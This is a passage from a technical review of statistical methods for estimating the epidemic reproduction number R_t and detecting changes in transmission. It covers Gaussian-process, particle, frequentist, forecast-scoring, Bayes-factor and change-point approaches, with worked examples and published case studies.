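EpiNow2 also lets R_t vary from day to day but assumes the changes are smooth. It describes them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. The main setting is the length scale, which determines how far apart two dates must be before the changes on those dates are nearly unrelated.

Binny, Lustig and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time estimation of the effective reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*, used EpiNow2 for the same New Zealand outbreak. The model has four steps:

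1. Calculate new infections from past infections, the generation interval and R_t.
2. Let R_t vary from day to day according to the Gaussian process.
3. Convert infections into expected reports, using the time from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to reporting.
4. Compare these with the actual counts, allowing for overdispersion and for the day of the week.

Because EpiNow2 estimates infections, it can date changes in transmission more accurately than a method that uses case counts directly. Binny and colleagues estimated that infections first peaked on 20 August, three days after the national lockdown began, while modelled case reports peaked on 27 August.

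Their prior for the length scale had a mean of 21 days. At that value, daily changes in R_t that are a week apart have a correlation of about 0.95, so if R_t is falling today, the model gives a high probability that it will still be falling at a similar rate next week. A one-night drop is almost impossible under this assumption. If we fix the length scale at 21 days in our example, and R_t typically varies by around 30%, a fit to the whole record spreads most of the drop over roughly two and a half weeks, centred on the true date. A length scale of seven days would shorten this to about a week.

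EpiNow2 estimates the length scale together with R_t, so a sharp drop in R_t can shorten the estimated length scale. But the same length scale applies to the whole series, so a value short enough to fit the drop also lets R_t fluctuate more in quiet periods.

### Particle methods

EpiNow2 explores possible values of R_t with a simulation technique that has to start again when new data arrive. Particle methods instead update the previous day's results. In *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025), Steyn, Parag and colleagues explain the simplest version, the bootstrap filter. The analyst creates thousands of "particles", each a possible history of R_t and perhaps of infections, and every day:

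1. moves each particle forward by simulating one day of the model;
2. gives it a weight equal to the probability of the new count under that particle;
3. draws a new set of particles at random, in proportion to the weights.

Particles that predicted the count badly mostly disappear, and copies of the better ones replace them. After many rounds, nearly all particles share the same early history, which makes estimates for that period unreliable. Steyn and colleagues therefore resample only the most recent part of each history, for example the last 30 days.

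A particle filter is a method of calculation, so the model still determines how fast R_t can change. With EpiFilter's model, a particle filter should reproduce EpiFilter's results, and Steyn and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check on the code. Particle filters let an analyst add features such as late reports or imported cases without deriving new equations.

Steyn and colleagues fitted a random walk on the logarithm of R_t to New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave. They estimated the standard deviation of its daily steps, σ, at 0.24, so R_t could easily change by a quarter from one day to the next. With that value, the estimate in our example falls to about 0.98 after one day and 0.82 after three, but the interval eventually runs from roughly 0.58 to 1.10.

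In the New Zealand data, the particles supported R_t peaking either at about 7.3 on 17 March or at about 5.8 on 22 March. A single averaged curve would hide these two possibilities. Both values probably overstate local transmission, because many cases in that wave came from abroad and this simple model attributed new infections to earlier cases in the country.

### Several age groups

*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) extends particle methods to four age groups. Temfack and Wyse studied COVID-19 in Ireland from 1 March to 17 July 2022, using data on daily contacts between the groups. Each group has its own susceptibility (the risk of infection per contact), which varies over time.

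Susceptibility follows a second-order random walk, in which the random steps change the slope instead of the level, so by default the latest trend continues. This gives smoother curves, but they can overshoot. If we apply the same walk to R_t in our example, with a typical value from the model's prior (σ = 0.02), the estimate falls below 1 on the third day and reaches about 0.7 after a week before returning to 0.8. An analyst could mistake the return for a small resurgence.

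Temfack and Wyse found that people aged 65 and over were the most susceptible group for most of the period, but each infected person in that group caused at most about 0.61 further infections because older people had fewer contacts. The 25–44 group contributed most to the summer wave. These results depend partly on the assumed contacts. When they changed school, work or community contacts by 30%, estimated susceptibility changed by up to 20% and the groups' contributions to transmission changed by at most 9%. Ireland also restricted testing to higher-risk groups during the study, which may have affected the comparison between ages.

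Age groups matter for detecting a change because the overall R_t can move even when no group's transmission has changed. Suppose infected younger adults each infect 1.3 people on average and infected older people 0.6. If younger adults account for 80% of total infectiousness, the overall ratio of new cases to total infectiousness is 1.16. If their share falls to half, the ratio is 0.95, so a model without age groups would show R_t falling below 1.

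The method takes a lot of computing time. One run over the full period used 800 sets of parameters, each with between 300 and 1,000 particles, and took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores. The filtered estimates are also not exactly what an analyst would have had at the time, because Temfack and Wyse calculated the weekday corrections from the last 16 weeks of data and applied them to the whole period.

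### Fast frequentist estimators

Frequentist methods don't use a prior, so they need another way to limit how much R_t varies. They usually penalize curves that bend too much. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) uses such a penalty in a method called ConvRt, which first estimates daily infections from reported cases and then estimates R_t from those infections. Both curves are splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly.

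The setting λ controls how strongly ConvRt penalises curvature in R_t. A large λ spreads a sudden drop over many days, while a small one lets the curve follow noise. ConvRt fits the curve with several values of λ, leaving out some of the days each time, and compares how well the fits predict the missing counts.

Goldwasser and colleagues compared six estimators on simulated data with known R_t. The table shows the average absolute error for two retrospective tests and one real-time test. The real-time test used the last seven days of data at each of 18 weekly forecast origins.

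| Estimator | R_t moves in jumps | R_t rises and falls smoothly | Simulated influenza, real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| EpiNow2 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| estimateR | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| EpiEstim | 0.049 | 0.299 | 0.072 |
| EpiLPS | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.065 |
| rtestim | 0.034 | 0.214 | 0.067 |

ConvRt took one to three seconds per fit, while EpiNow2 took between 20 minutes and more than two hours. The last three estimators in the table treat case reports as if they were infections, so their curves lag behind the true R_t. Much of their error in the smooth test comes from this lag, so shifting the curves back by the typical reporting delay would make their errors smaller than those in the table.

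ConvRt's average error was small, but around each jump in transmission its estimated curve was too smooth and its intervals missed the true value. Adding a step at the known date of the change brought the average error well below 0.01. That is useful for measuring the effect of a lockdown, but not for finding out whether transmission changed.

The rtestim software uses a different penalty, trend filtering, which allows a few sharp bends while keeping the rest of the curve smooth. Goldwasser (2026) developed a related method in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, a dissertation that also examines measures such as the case-fatality rate. Dividing current deaths by earlier cases gives a biased estimate when the fatality rate is changing, because those deaths come from people who fell ill at different times. The instantaneous R_t avoids this bias because it relates new infections to the people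 infected earlier who could have caused them. But methods that ignore the delay between infection and reporting are still biased, especially around interventions.

### The latest date

All these methods are least reliable for the latest date, which matters most in an outbreak, because there are no later cases yet to correct the estimate. EpiFilter's smoothing uses later cases to revise earlier estimates, so its smoothed and filtered estimates are identical for the latest date.

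Reporting delays make the problem worse for methods that estimate infections. For influenza hospitalisations, Goldwasser and colleagues assumed an average of 5.7 days between infection and report. If R_t drops today, only about a tenth of today's infections will have been reported three days from now. Until more are reported, the model mostly extends the earlier curve. For this reason, Binny and colleagues marked the last nine days of their estimates as based on partial data.

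In Bayesian models such as EpiNow2, one prior controls both how smooth the R_t curve is and how it continues at the end. ConvRt controls these separately, using a second setting, γ, to pull the most recent part of the curve towards a constant R_t, more strongly closer to the latest date.

For the 2023/24 influenza season in the United States, R_t on 31 December was about 0.9 when estimated from the whole season's data. With only the data available that day, ConvRt estimated 1.0 and EpiNow2 1.1. Fits with a large γ missed the decline almost entirely, while fits with a small γ and a small λ exaggerated it. By 28 January, the more strongly smoothed fits were flat and just below 1 for every value of γ that Goldwasser and colleagues tried.

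Analysts can therefore check an apparent change at the latest date by varying the assumption about how the curve ends. If the change appears under only some reasonable assumptions, there is not yet enough data to establish it.

Over the whole season, ConvRt's real-time 95% intervals contained its own later estimates 96% of the time, while EpiNow2's intervals contained its own later estimates 76% of the time. This measures consistency more than accuracy, because the later estimates could also be wrong.

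In their German comparison, Brockhaus and colleagues also counted how often a recent estimate and its later revision fell on opposite sides of 1. For two of the eight groups, this happened more than a third of the time. The share roughly halved when they counted only moves from below 0.97 to above 1.03 or the reverse, so many of the switches were tiny revisions to estimates already close to 1.

### A wrong generation interval

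All these estimators also need a generation interval. If the assumed interval is too long, estimates move further from 1 in both directions, and if it is too short they move closer. Suppose every true interval lasts exactly five days and R_t drops from 1.5 to 0.8, this time with total infectiousness free to change. Once growth has settled at its new rate, the fixed-interval formula gives:

| Assumed interval | R_t before | R_t after | Apparent reduction |
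|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.28 | 0.87 | 31% |
| 5 days (correct) | 1.50 | 0.80 | 47% |
| 8 days | 1.91 | 0.70 | 63% |

All three analysts would agree that the outbreak went from growth to decline, but they would disagree about how well an intervention had worked.

The agreement about growth and decline can also fail just after a change. For the first five days after the drop, the analyst who assumes eight days would estimate 1.02, because they would compare new cases with the smaller count from eight days earlier instead of the count from five days earlier. The estimate would then fall to 0.54 for three days as the lower counts led to even fewer new cases, so one change would look like several. Real intervals vary, which softens these jumps, but a wrong interval can still distort the timing.

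The interval can change during an outbreak. If it shortens from five days to four while each case still infects 1.5 people, cases grow faster. An analyst who keeps using five days would eventually estimate R_t at 1.66 and might report that each case was infecting more people. Binny and colleagues cite average estimates of 5.5 days for the Alpha variant of SARS-CoV-2 and 4.7 for Delta, and Brockhaus and colleagues note that many groups kept using uncertain values that dated from the start of the pandemic.

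### How far do estimators disagree?

Brockhaus and colleagues compared eight research groups' estimates of R_t for Germany between April 2020 and June 2021. On average, two groups' estimates for the same day differed by 0.15. The closest pair of groups differed by 0.03 and the furthest pair by 0.32. These are large gaps, given that most estimates were between 0.75 and 1.25.

They then reran the methods with the same case data, the same generation interval and, for methods that use a window, a seven-day window. They also shifted the curves in time to line them up. The differences between groups fell to between 0.01 and 0.07. Changing the window or the generation interval alone had more effect than changing the statistical method. An analyst who sees two published R_t values differ should therefore compare these settings first.

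Even with the same settings, sliding-window methods gave much narrower uncertainty intervals than the more complex models. When Brockhaus and colleagues replaced the Poisson distribution in the sliding-window method with one that allows overdispersion, its intervals became about as wide as those of one of the complex models.

Forecasters often combine several models, and *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (2026) suggests that disagreements between R_t estimators could be a reason to use several of them together. Brockhaus and colleagues are more cautious. The estimates usually come from the same case counts, so they are not independent evidence. Five estimators could all show a drop in R_t because of the same week of missing reports. If groups assume different generation intervals, it is also unclear what the average of their estimates represents.

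## Can comparing forecasts show that the dynamics have changed?

A model in which R_t can vary will nearly always fit past counts better than one with a constant R, because it can follow the noise. It loses this advantage when the models are compared on forecasts. Suppose R never changes and the counts are Poisson. If an analyst picks the best R for each week after seeing that week's cases, the log probability of the data is about 0.5 a week higher than with the true R. If the analyst instead forecasts each week from the previous week's estimate, allowing for its uncertainty, the log probability is about 0.35 a week lower than with the true R.

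If a varying model consistently forecasts better than a constant one, the improvement is probably not due to chance alone. Transmission may have changed, but the constant model could also be flawed in some other way.

The test works as follows:

1. Choose a forecast origin and hide all later data.
2. Fit a constant-transmission model and a varying one to the data as they stood on that date.
3. Have both models forecast the next week's cases as a probability distribution.
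4. When the count arrives, score both forecasts.
5. Move the origin forward a week and repeat.

The two models should use the same generation interval and account for overdispersion in the same way, so that they differ only in whether R can change. Analysts used the same design, with forecasts from successive origins, in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak.

### Scoring one week

Suppose past cases give a total infectiousness of 100 for the coming week. The constant model estimates R at 1.3, so it expects 130 cases. The varying model puts R at 1.0 and expects 100. The week brings 104 cases. If we treat both values of R as exact and the counts as Poisson, the scores are:

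| | Constant model (R = 1.3) | Varying model (R = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly 104 cases | 0.24% | 3.6% |
| Log score | −6.0 | −3.3 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 20 | 3 |
| Bias | +0.98 | −0.32 |

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual count, so higher is better. The varying model gains 2.7 log units here. A forecast that assigns the actual count a probability near zero scores so low that one such week can outweigh many good ones.

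The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast was from the count. It is the average distance between the count and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Lower scores are better, and the units are cases. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

Bias shows the direction of the error. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the share of the forecast above the actual count minus the share below. It runs from −1, when the whole forecast was too low, to +1, when it was all too high. If transmission has fallen, we would expect a constant model to show positive bias week after week.

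Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match what happens, which analysts can judge only over many forecasts. For example, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the counts. For a more complete check, Funk and colleagues find where each count fell within its forecast distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and test whether these positions are evenly spread. An uneven spread means the forecasts are miscalibrated, but an even spread doesn't prove that they are good, because a forecaster who gives the same wide distribution every week can also pass.

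### From log scores to a Bayes factor

The log score has a property that makes it especially useful for this test. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole series of counts is a product of one-step forecasts:

P(y_1, …, y_T) = P(y_1) × P(y_2 | y_1) × … × P(y_T | y_1, …, y_(T−1))

The left side is the model's marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to all the data after averaging over its possible parameter values. Each factor on the right is the probability the model gave to the next count after being fitted to the earlier ones. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of the one-step log scores, and the difference between two models' summed scores is the logarithm of their Bayes factor.

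The statistician Philip Dawid based his prequential approach on this idea, judging a model only by its successive forecasts. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) uses the same identity to update the weights of two epidemic models as each count arrives.

In the example, a gain of 2.7 log units means the week's count was about 15 times as probable under R = 1.0 as under R = 1.3, assuming Poisson noise. If the variance is three times as large, the gain falls to about 0.9 and the probability ratio to about 2.4. The CRPS gap shrinks much less, from about 17 cases to 12. CRPS is a good measure of how far off a forecast was, but analysts can't convert it into a Bayes factor.

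The identity holds only for one-step forecasts that include the uncertainty in the parameters. It also covers the first forecasts, which depend heavily on the prior. An analyst who starts scoring after, say, five weeks gets the Bayes factor for the remaining data given those five weeks. This is often more informative, because otherwise a poor prior for R can determine the result before there is much data.

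### How quickly does a varying model pull ahead?

The varying model usually can't forecast the change itself. It can only adapt once the change has affected the counts, and until then its flexibility costs it something. We can work out both effects for a sliding window with a formula from Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*. If the forecast mean is m and the window contains C cases, then, ignoring a small term from the prior,

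variance of the forecast = m × (1 + m/C)

A short window contains fewer cases, so its forecasts are wider. Suppose total infectiousness is 100 every week and R is 1.3 for ten weeks, then drops to 1.0. One model estimates R from all the data so far and the other uses only the latest week. If every count equals its expected value, the scores compare like this:

| Period | Forecast from all data (variance) | Forecast from latest week (variance) | Gain for one-week window |
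|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks before the drop | 130 (shrinks to 144) | 130 (260) | −2.0 in total |
| First week after | 130 (143) | 130 (260) | +1.2 |
| Second week after | 127 (139) | 100 (200) | +2.6 |

In the first week after the drop, both models forecast 130 cases, but only 100 occur. The one-week window still scores better because its wider forecast gave more probability to that count. Its estimate of R improves its forecasts only from the second week. By then its total lead is only 1.9 log units, a ratio of about 6, because it scored worse than the other model during the ten stable weeks.

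Parag and Donnelly use this trade-off to choose the window. For each possible length, they forecast each day's count from the window before it and add up the negative log scores. This total is the accumulated prediction error, and they choose the length that minimizes it. They can update the choice daily by adding one term to each total when a new count arrives.

In simulations of 1,000 epidemics for each of four patterns of transmission, the chosen window grew longer while R_t was stable. After a step change in R_t, the window usually shrank sharply, so a sudden switch to a shorter window can be a warning that transmission has changed. The signal was weaker when an already growing epidemic started growing faster, because the case curve kept much the same shape.

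The results were harder to interpret with real data. For influenza in Baltimore in 1918 and SARS in Hong Kong in 2003, the method selected a two-day window, the shortest that Parag and Donnelly allowed. The 95% forecast intervals from this window contained a further 8–10% of the daily counts compared with those from a weekly window, but the R_t estimates became very erratic. It seems unlikely that transmission changed that much every two days.

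Parag and Donnelly suggest that short windows compensated for overdispersion, and this may also have favoured the two-day window for Auckland. The explanation probably holds only if the extra variation lasts for several days, as it might with a large cluster. If the variation were independent from day to day, a short window's wider forecast would help on the day of an outlier, but the outlier would then make the next forecasts worse by about as much as the wider forecast had helped.

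### When forecasts suddenly get worse

An analyst can also look for a change without a second model, by checking whether the current model forecasts worse than it used to. Econometricians call such a decline a forecast breakdown. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a test that compares the errors of new forecasts with the model's average error on the data used to fit it. They call the difference a surprise loss and test whether the average surprise loss is larger than chance would explain.

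With R = 1.3 and a total infectiousness of 100, the constant model has an average log score of about −3.9 when it is correct. If only 100 cases occur, its score is −7.0, so the surprise loss is 3.1.

Forecast errors usually grow with the number of cases. If the expected count rises from 130 to 1,300, even a perfect model's average log score falls to about −5.0, and its absolute errors roughly triple. A naive test could therefore indicate a breakdown only because the outbreak had grown. To avoid this, the analyst can compare each score with the average score the model should get at that number of cases.

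A forecast breakdown, like a revised estimate, could come from a change in R_t or from a week of missing reports. Comparing two models is slightly more informative because it shows whether letting R_t vary fixes the problem.

### Ebola in Sierra Leone

Funk and colleagues ran something very close to the full test on Ebola in Western Area, Sierra Leone. They refitted their model every week from the third week of the 27-week epidemic. The model divided people into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups (an SEIR model) and let the transmission rate follow a random walk. The version that forecast best kept the rate at its latest estimate.

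They compared it with the same kind of model with a constant transmission rate, and with two simple models that don't include transmission. One was autoregressive, meaning it predicted the next count from the last one. The other assumed that the current number of weekly cases would continue. The table shows the average ranked probability score, which is the CRPS for whole numbers, and the bias three weeks ahead.

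| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead | Bias at 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying transmission | 31 | 50 | 81 | +0.30 |
| Constant transmission | 97 | 120 | 160 | +0.45 |
| Autoregressive | 31 | 43 | 53 | −0.17 |
| Same number of cases | 35 | 48 | 60 | −0.06 |

The constant model did badly at every horizon. It missed the downturn, and its forecasts were much too high. This is consistent with the varying model's estimates, in which the reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.3 in early February. Too few people had been infected for a shortage of susceptibles to explain the fall, so the comparison is good evidence against constant transmission.

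The constant model's one-week forecasts were also nearly four times as wide as the varying model's. Funk and colleagues estimated overdispersion separately for each model, so the constant model could probably absorb part of its misfit to the decline as noise. Checking only whether the counts fell inside the intervals would have underestimated the problem.

However, both simple models forecast more accurately than the varying model two and three weeks ahead. Their better forecasts are not evidence against Ebola spreading from case to case. The varying model overpredicted because it kept the transmission rate fixed during each forecast, while the real rate was falling. The autoregressive model doesn't estimate a transmission rate, so it avoided that error, but it doesn't explain the decline.

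The forecasting method also mattered a great deal. Funk and colleagues made forecasts from the same fitted model in 16 ways. The best versions were well calibrated one and two weeks ahead, but all eight that added random variation to the forecasts, including the one they had published during the epidemic, were miscalibrated at every horizon. If they had used the published version for the test, the advantage of letting transmission vary could have looked smaller, even though the estimated transmission rates would have been the same.

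### Models that take turns winning

In the Ebola evaluation, the same model was the best calibrated for almost the whole epidemic. In other comparisons, the top-ranked model changes over time, but the date of that change isn't necessarily the date when transmission changed.

Temfack and Wyse's sequential ensemble combines an SEIR model with a Hawkes process, which predicts new cases from a weighted sum of past ones, much like the renewal model. They weight the two models by the probability each assigned to the latest count. For influenza in Ireland, the Hawkes process received more weight than the SEIR model while transmission was changing quickly. But both models allow transmission to vary, so a switch between them isn't evidence that transmission varied rather than stayed constant. Temfack and Wyse likewise note that a change in which model performs better does not imply that the disease's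 parameters have changed.

Their simulations also show that the model that tracks cases better can estimate R_t less accurately. In one scenario, the data came from a Hawkes process whose R_t fell from 1.5 to 0.8. The SEIR model tracked daily cases better, with a CRPS of 1.7 against 2.2 for the Hawkes process, but its error in R_t was about twice as large. These scores measure tracking rather than forecasting, because the estimates had already used each day's count. In the forecasts that followed, the two models were almost equally accurate on cases, and the Hawkes process was still much more accurate on R_t.

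In another scenario, transmission began to rise just after the forecast origin. Neither the individual models nor their average predicted the surge. We should expect this, because the data up to the origin contained no sign of it.

The 2022 mpox outbreak in the United States gives a real example of the lead changing hands. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, made nine 14-day forecasts with an SEIR model and an autoregressive model. The SEIR model's transmission rate varied up to each origin and then stayed fixed. They used the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and counts that fall outside them. Lower is better. Adding up their scores gives:

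| Forecast origins | SEIR model | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August to 1 September (three forecasts) | 465 | 406 |
| 15 September to 24 November (six forecasts) | 108 | 133 |
| All nine | 573 | 539 |

The autoregressive model outperformed the SEIR model in all three forecasts around the peak, but the SEIR model did better in all six afterwards. Neither predicted the turning point in early August, when their 95% intervals contained only 57% and 43% of the daily counts, respectively. Temfack and Wyse attribute the SEIR model's poorer early performance partly to its fixed transmission rate during each forecast, which made it slow to respond near the peak.

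The totals also depend on how the forecasts are scored. The SEIR model scored better in six of the nine forecasts but has the worse total, because errors are much larger when there are hundreds of cases a day. The average score therefore mostly reflects performance in August. Scoring the logarithm of the counts would give the quieter months more weight.

Neither comparison included a constant-transmission model, so neither is a direct test for a change. The mpox forecasts also used the final data, without the reporting delays that forecasters faced in 2022.

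### Pretrained models and agents

Some recent machine-learning forecasting models are designed to handle regime changes without retraining. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a language model to predict, in five categories, whether COVID-19 hospitalisations in each US state will rise, fall or stay stable. The language model stays fixed, but after each week the agent stores its errors and the lessons drawn from them, and it retrieves relevant ones for later forecasts.

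Between June 2021 and December 2022, as five different variants dominated in turn, the agent chose the right category 62.9% of the time. The same language model without the memory was right 56.1% of the time. After a new variant took over, the agent's accuracy took two weeks to reach its later average for that variant, compared with five weeks without the memory. Periodically retraining the language model on new data hardly helped, as accuracy was 56.6% and the delay was still five weeks.

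The agent also has a simple breakdown test, which registers a change when the average forecast error rises more than two standard deviations above its earlier level or when surveillance data show a new dominant variant. Four of its seven alarms came from the variant data and three from forecast errors. The design is practical, but the variant data already identify a biological change. The three error alarms are more relevant to whether comparing forecasts can reveal changed dynamics, though the forecasts alone can't show whether transmission, testing or hospital admissions policy caused them.

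*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested a pretrained model on disease data from Thailand around known policy changes. Telling the model the date of the change reduced its error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before it. The benefit faded after the change as new counts arrived. The experiment shows how much a known date can help a forecaster, but the model didn't have to find the date from the data.

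### Winning without a change in transmission

A varying model can beat a constant one even though R_t has never changed. Suppose total infectiousness is 100 a day, R_t is always 1, and we compare EpiFilter at its default setting with a Poisson model that knows the true R. In a normal approximation, the average results are:

| Actual variance of the counts | EpiFilter's gain per day | Gain after 30 days |
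|---|---|---|
| 100 (Poisson) | −0.26 | −7.7 |
| 300 (three times Poisson) | +0.19 | +5.7 |

With Poisson counts, the constant model forecasts much better than EpiFilter. With overdispersed counts, EpiFilter leads by 5.7 log units after a month, which looks like a Bayes factor of about 300 in favour of varying transmission. But EpiFilter leads because its forecasts match the noise more closely. It allows R_t to change each day, which gives its forecasts a variance of about 260, compared with 100 for the constant model and an actual variance of 300.

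With the correct variance, the constant model moves back ahead of EpiFilter by about 0.26 a day. An analyst should therefore allow for overdispersion in both models before interpreting the difference. Any error that a varying R_t can partly absorb, such as a weekly reporting pattern or a fall in testing, can cause the same problem.

Plotting the running total of the differences in log score also helps. In the overdispersion example, EpiFilter's lead grows fairly steadily from the first day. If transmission really drops partway through, the varying model should lose slowly at first and then gain quickly. A steady gain suggests a general flaw in the constant model. A sharp turn suggests that something happened around that time, though a large reporting backlog would produce one as well as a change in transmission.

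### Losing after a real change

Comparing forecasts can also miss a real change, particularly when there are few cases. In the earlier example, where R dropped from 1.3 to 1.0, the one-week window gained 3.8 log units in the two weeks after the drop. With a tenth as many cases, so that weekly counts fall from 13 to 10, it loses 0.1. Transmission has changed by the same amount, but an estimate based on ten cases is too uncertain to improve the forecast.

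Delays between infection and reporting make a change in transmission harder to detect by comparing forecasts. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*, forecast simulated Ebola outbreaks by holding the transmission rate at its latest value. Their forecasts were good when nothing changed, but poor just before peaks and when an outbreak resurged. They assumed about six days from infection to symptoms and another week until a case was reported, so the "latest" transmission rate was largely an extrapolation. A model with a varying transmission rate could therefore keep forecasting worse than one with a constant rate for two weeks after a real change.

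Noise in the estimates can also look like a pattern in the epidemic. In *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping of the risk*, Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues (2021) forecast the West African Ebola epidemic from online outbreak reports. They estimated R from two weeks of data and held it constant for the next four weeks. Their 95% intervals contained 67% of weekly counts when the epidemic was stable, 40% when it was declining and 31% when it was growing. Forecasts tended to be too high during growth and too low during decline.

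One explanation is that growth and decline both slowed during the four weeks. But Bhatia and colleagues classified an epidemic as growing only if the whole 95% interval for R was above 1. This rule tends to select fortnights in which chance pushed the estimate up, so the forecasts that followed would be somewhat too high even if R had stayed the same. Forecasts for epidemics classified as declining would be somewhat too low for the same reason. This weakens the direction of the errors as evidence that transmission changed.

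### Counting the same week more than once

Overlapping forecasts are not independent evidence, as the Liberian errors showed. If analysts make a four-week forecast every week, each week's count appears in four forecasts made in different weeks.

This matters most when you add up log scores. Suppose the varying model gains 2.7 log units on one week's count at each of four horizons. These gains sum to 10.9, which would correspond to a Bayes factor of about 50,000. But the one-step forecast for that week gives a Bayes factor of only 15. The chain rule uses each count once, so only the one-step scores add up to a log Bayes factor.

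Overlapping forecasts can also make the average difference in score between two models look more certain than it is. If an analyst forecasts total cases over the next four weeks and repeats this every week, neighbouring totals share three weeks of data. In a long series where the weekly differences between the models are independent, the true standard error of the average difference is about twice the value calculated by ignoring the overlap. Twenty such forecasts contain roughly as much information as five separate ones, and a z of 2.8 calculated without allowing for the overlap should be about 1.4.

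The analyst can allow for this correlation when calculating the standard error, or space the origins so that the forecasts don't overlap. Temfack and Wyse's mpox forecasts started 14 days apart and covered 14 days each, so no daily count appeared twice. But this spacing left only nine comparisons from an outbreak that lasted most of a year, and a new outbreak may provide only two or three. A change-point test can use the daily counts more directly and also estimates when the change happened.

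## How do change-point tests work while data are still arriving?

A change-point test compares how well the same case counts are explained by a constant R and by an R that jumped to a new value on some date. The comparison is simplest if the analyst chooses one candidate date before looking at the counts. During an outbreak, the analyst usually has to search for the date, and repeats the search whenever new cases arrive. Searching across dates and repeating the search both make false alarms more likely.

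### One value of R or two?

In the earlier example, the first window had 130 cases from a total infectiousness of 100, and the second had 120 cases from 120. The estimates of R were 1.30 and 1.00, and the z test gave 2.1, just beyond the conventional threshold. To calculate a Bayes factor for the same counts, the analyst also needs a prior for R, such as an exponential distribution with mean 2. The model without a change uses one value drawn from this prior for both windows, while the model with a change uses a separate value for each.

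The Bayes factor in favour of a change is 0.87, so the counts very slightly favour a constant R. Both models give the first window the same probability, so the Bayes factor depends only on how well each one predicts the 120 cases in the second. If R hasn't changed, the first window suggests about 156 cases, with a standard deviation of about 19, and the probability of exactly 120 is 0.29%. If R has changed, the first window gives no information about the second, so the forecast comes from the prior alone, and its 95% interval runs from about 6 cases to about 885. A count of 120 is unsurprising under that forecast, but so are hundreds of other counts, and its probability is only 0.25%. The Bayes factor is the second probability divided by the first.

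The z test measures only how badly a constant R fits, while the Bayes factor also depends on how vague the alternative is. With this prior, the two values of R would differ by 2 on average, and the chance of a gap smaller than 0.5 is 22%. The gap in the data was 0.3, which neither model predicted well.

The result therefore depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior for each R | Bayes factor for a change |
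|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 10 | 0.28 |
| Exponential, mean 2 | 0.87 |
| Gamma, mean 1.2, standard deviation 0.2 | 3.3 |

The first prior counts strongly against a change, although an analyst might choose it to be neutral. The third prior assumes that R is probably between 0.8 and 1.6, which is often more realistic, and gives modest support for a change. Even with this prior, an analyst who thought there was a 5% chance of a change at that date should raise it only to 15%. The prior matters much less with more data. With ten times as many cases and the same ratios, z would be 6.6 and the evidence would overwhelmingly favour a change under all three priors.

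### Measles outbreaks in the United Kingdom

Polyakov and Breban (2016), in *Bayesian Monitoring of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, compared a model with one value of R to a model with two, for infections that keep arriving from outside but die out because R is below 1. They used the sizes of separate outbreaks, in date order. Each imported case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, including itself, so larger outbreaks imply a higher R.

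Polyakov and Breban applied the method to 78 measles outbreaks in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2002. Fewer parents had their children vaccinated after 1998 because of a controversy over the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Jansen and colleagues had already split the record at the end of 1998 for this reason and found a higher R afterwards. Polyakov and Breban instead tried every possible split, and the best one came after the 35th outbreak, the last of 1998. R rose from 0.54 to 0.86, so the average number of cases per importation rose from about 2 to about 7.

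Polyakov and Breban call their measure of evidence a Bayes factor, but they calculated it by inserting the estimated values of R into the model instead of averaging over a prior. This makes a change look more likely. For our two windows, inserting the best-fitting values gives a ratio of 8.6, ten times the Bayes factor under the exponential prior with mean 2. They partly compensated by accepting a change only if twice the logarithm of the ratio was above 10, which requires a ratio of about 150. On this scale, the measles data reached 14, while our two windows would reach 4.3.

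The threshold must also be high because the analysts searched for the best split. When analysts choose the date with the largest z, the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3, even if they ignore the first and last 15% of the record. Twice the log ratio is roughly z squared, so the measles result corresponds to a z of about 3.7. That is still good evidence, and it is more convincing because the date matches the vaccine controversy, which the calculation didn't use.

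The analysis used the whole record, including 43 outbreaks after the split. In simulations where R rose from 0.6 to 0.85 halfway through, the average result passed the threshold only with about 100 outbreaks in total. Public health officials could therefore have needed years to detect the change in measles transmission this way.

### A running probability of a change

When the date of a change is unknown, a fully Bayesian analyst averages the Bayes factors for all possible dates, weighting each by how likely that date was beforehand. If there are ten equally likely dates, and the Bayes factor is 20 for one and 1 for the other nine, the overall Bayes factor is 2.9, so reporting only the 20 would exaggerate the evidence.

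Online change-point detection does this averaging as the data arrive. The analyst keeps a list of possible dates for the most recent change, including the possibility that there hasn't been one, and gives each a probability. When a new count arrives, they:

1. forecast the count separately for each date on the list, using only the data since that date;
2. multiply each date's probability by the probability its forecast gave to the actual count;
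3. add the possibility that R changes before the next count, using a chance fixed in advance;
4. rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

An alarm goes off when the total probability of a change passes a threshold, such as 90%.

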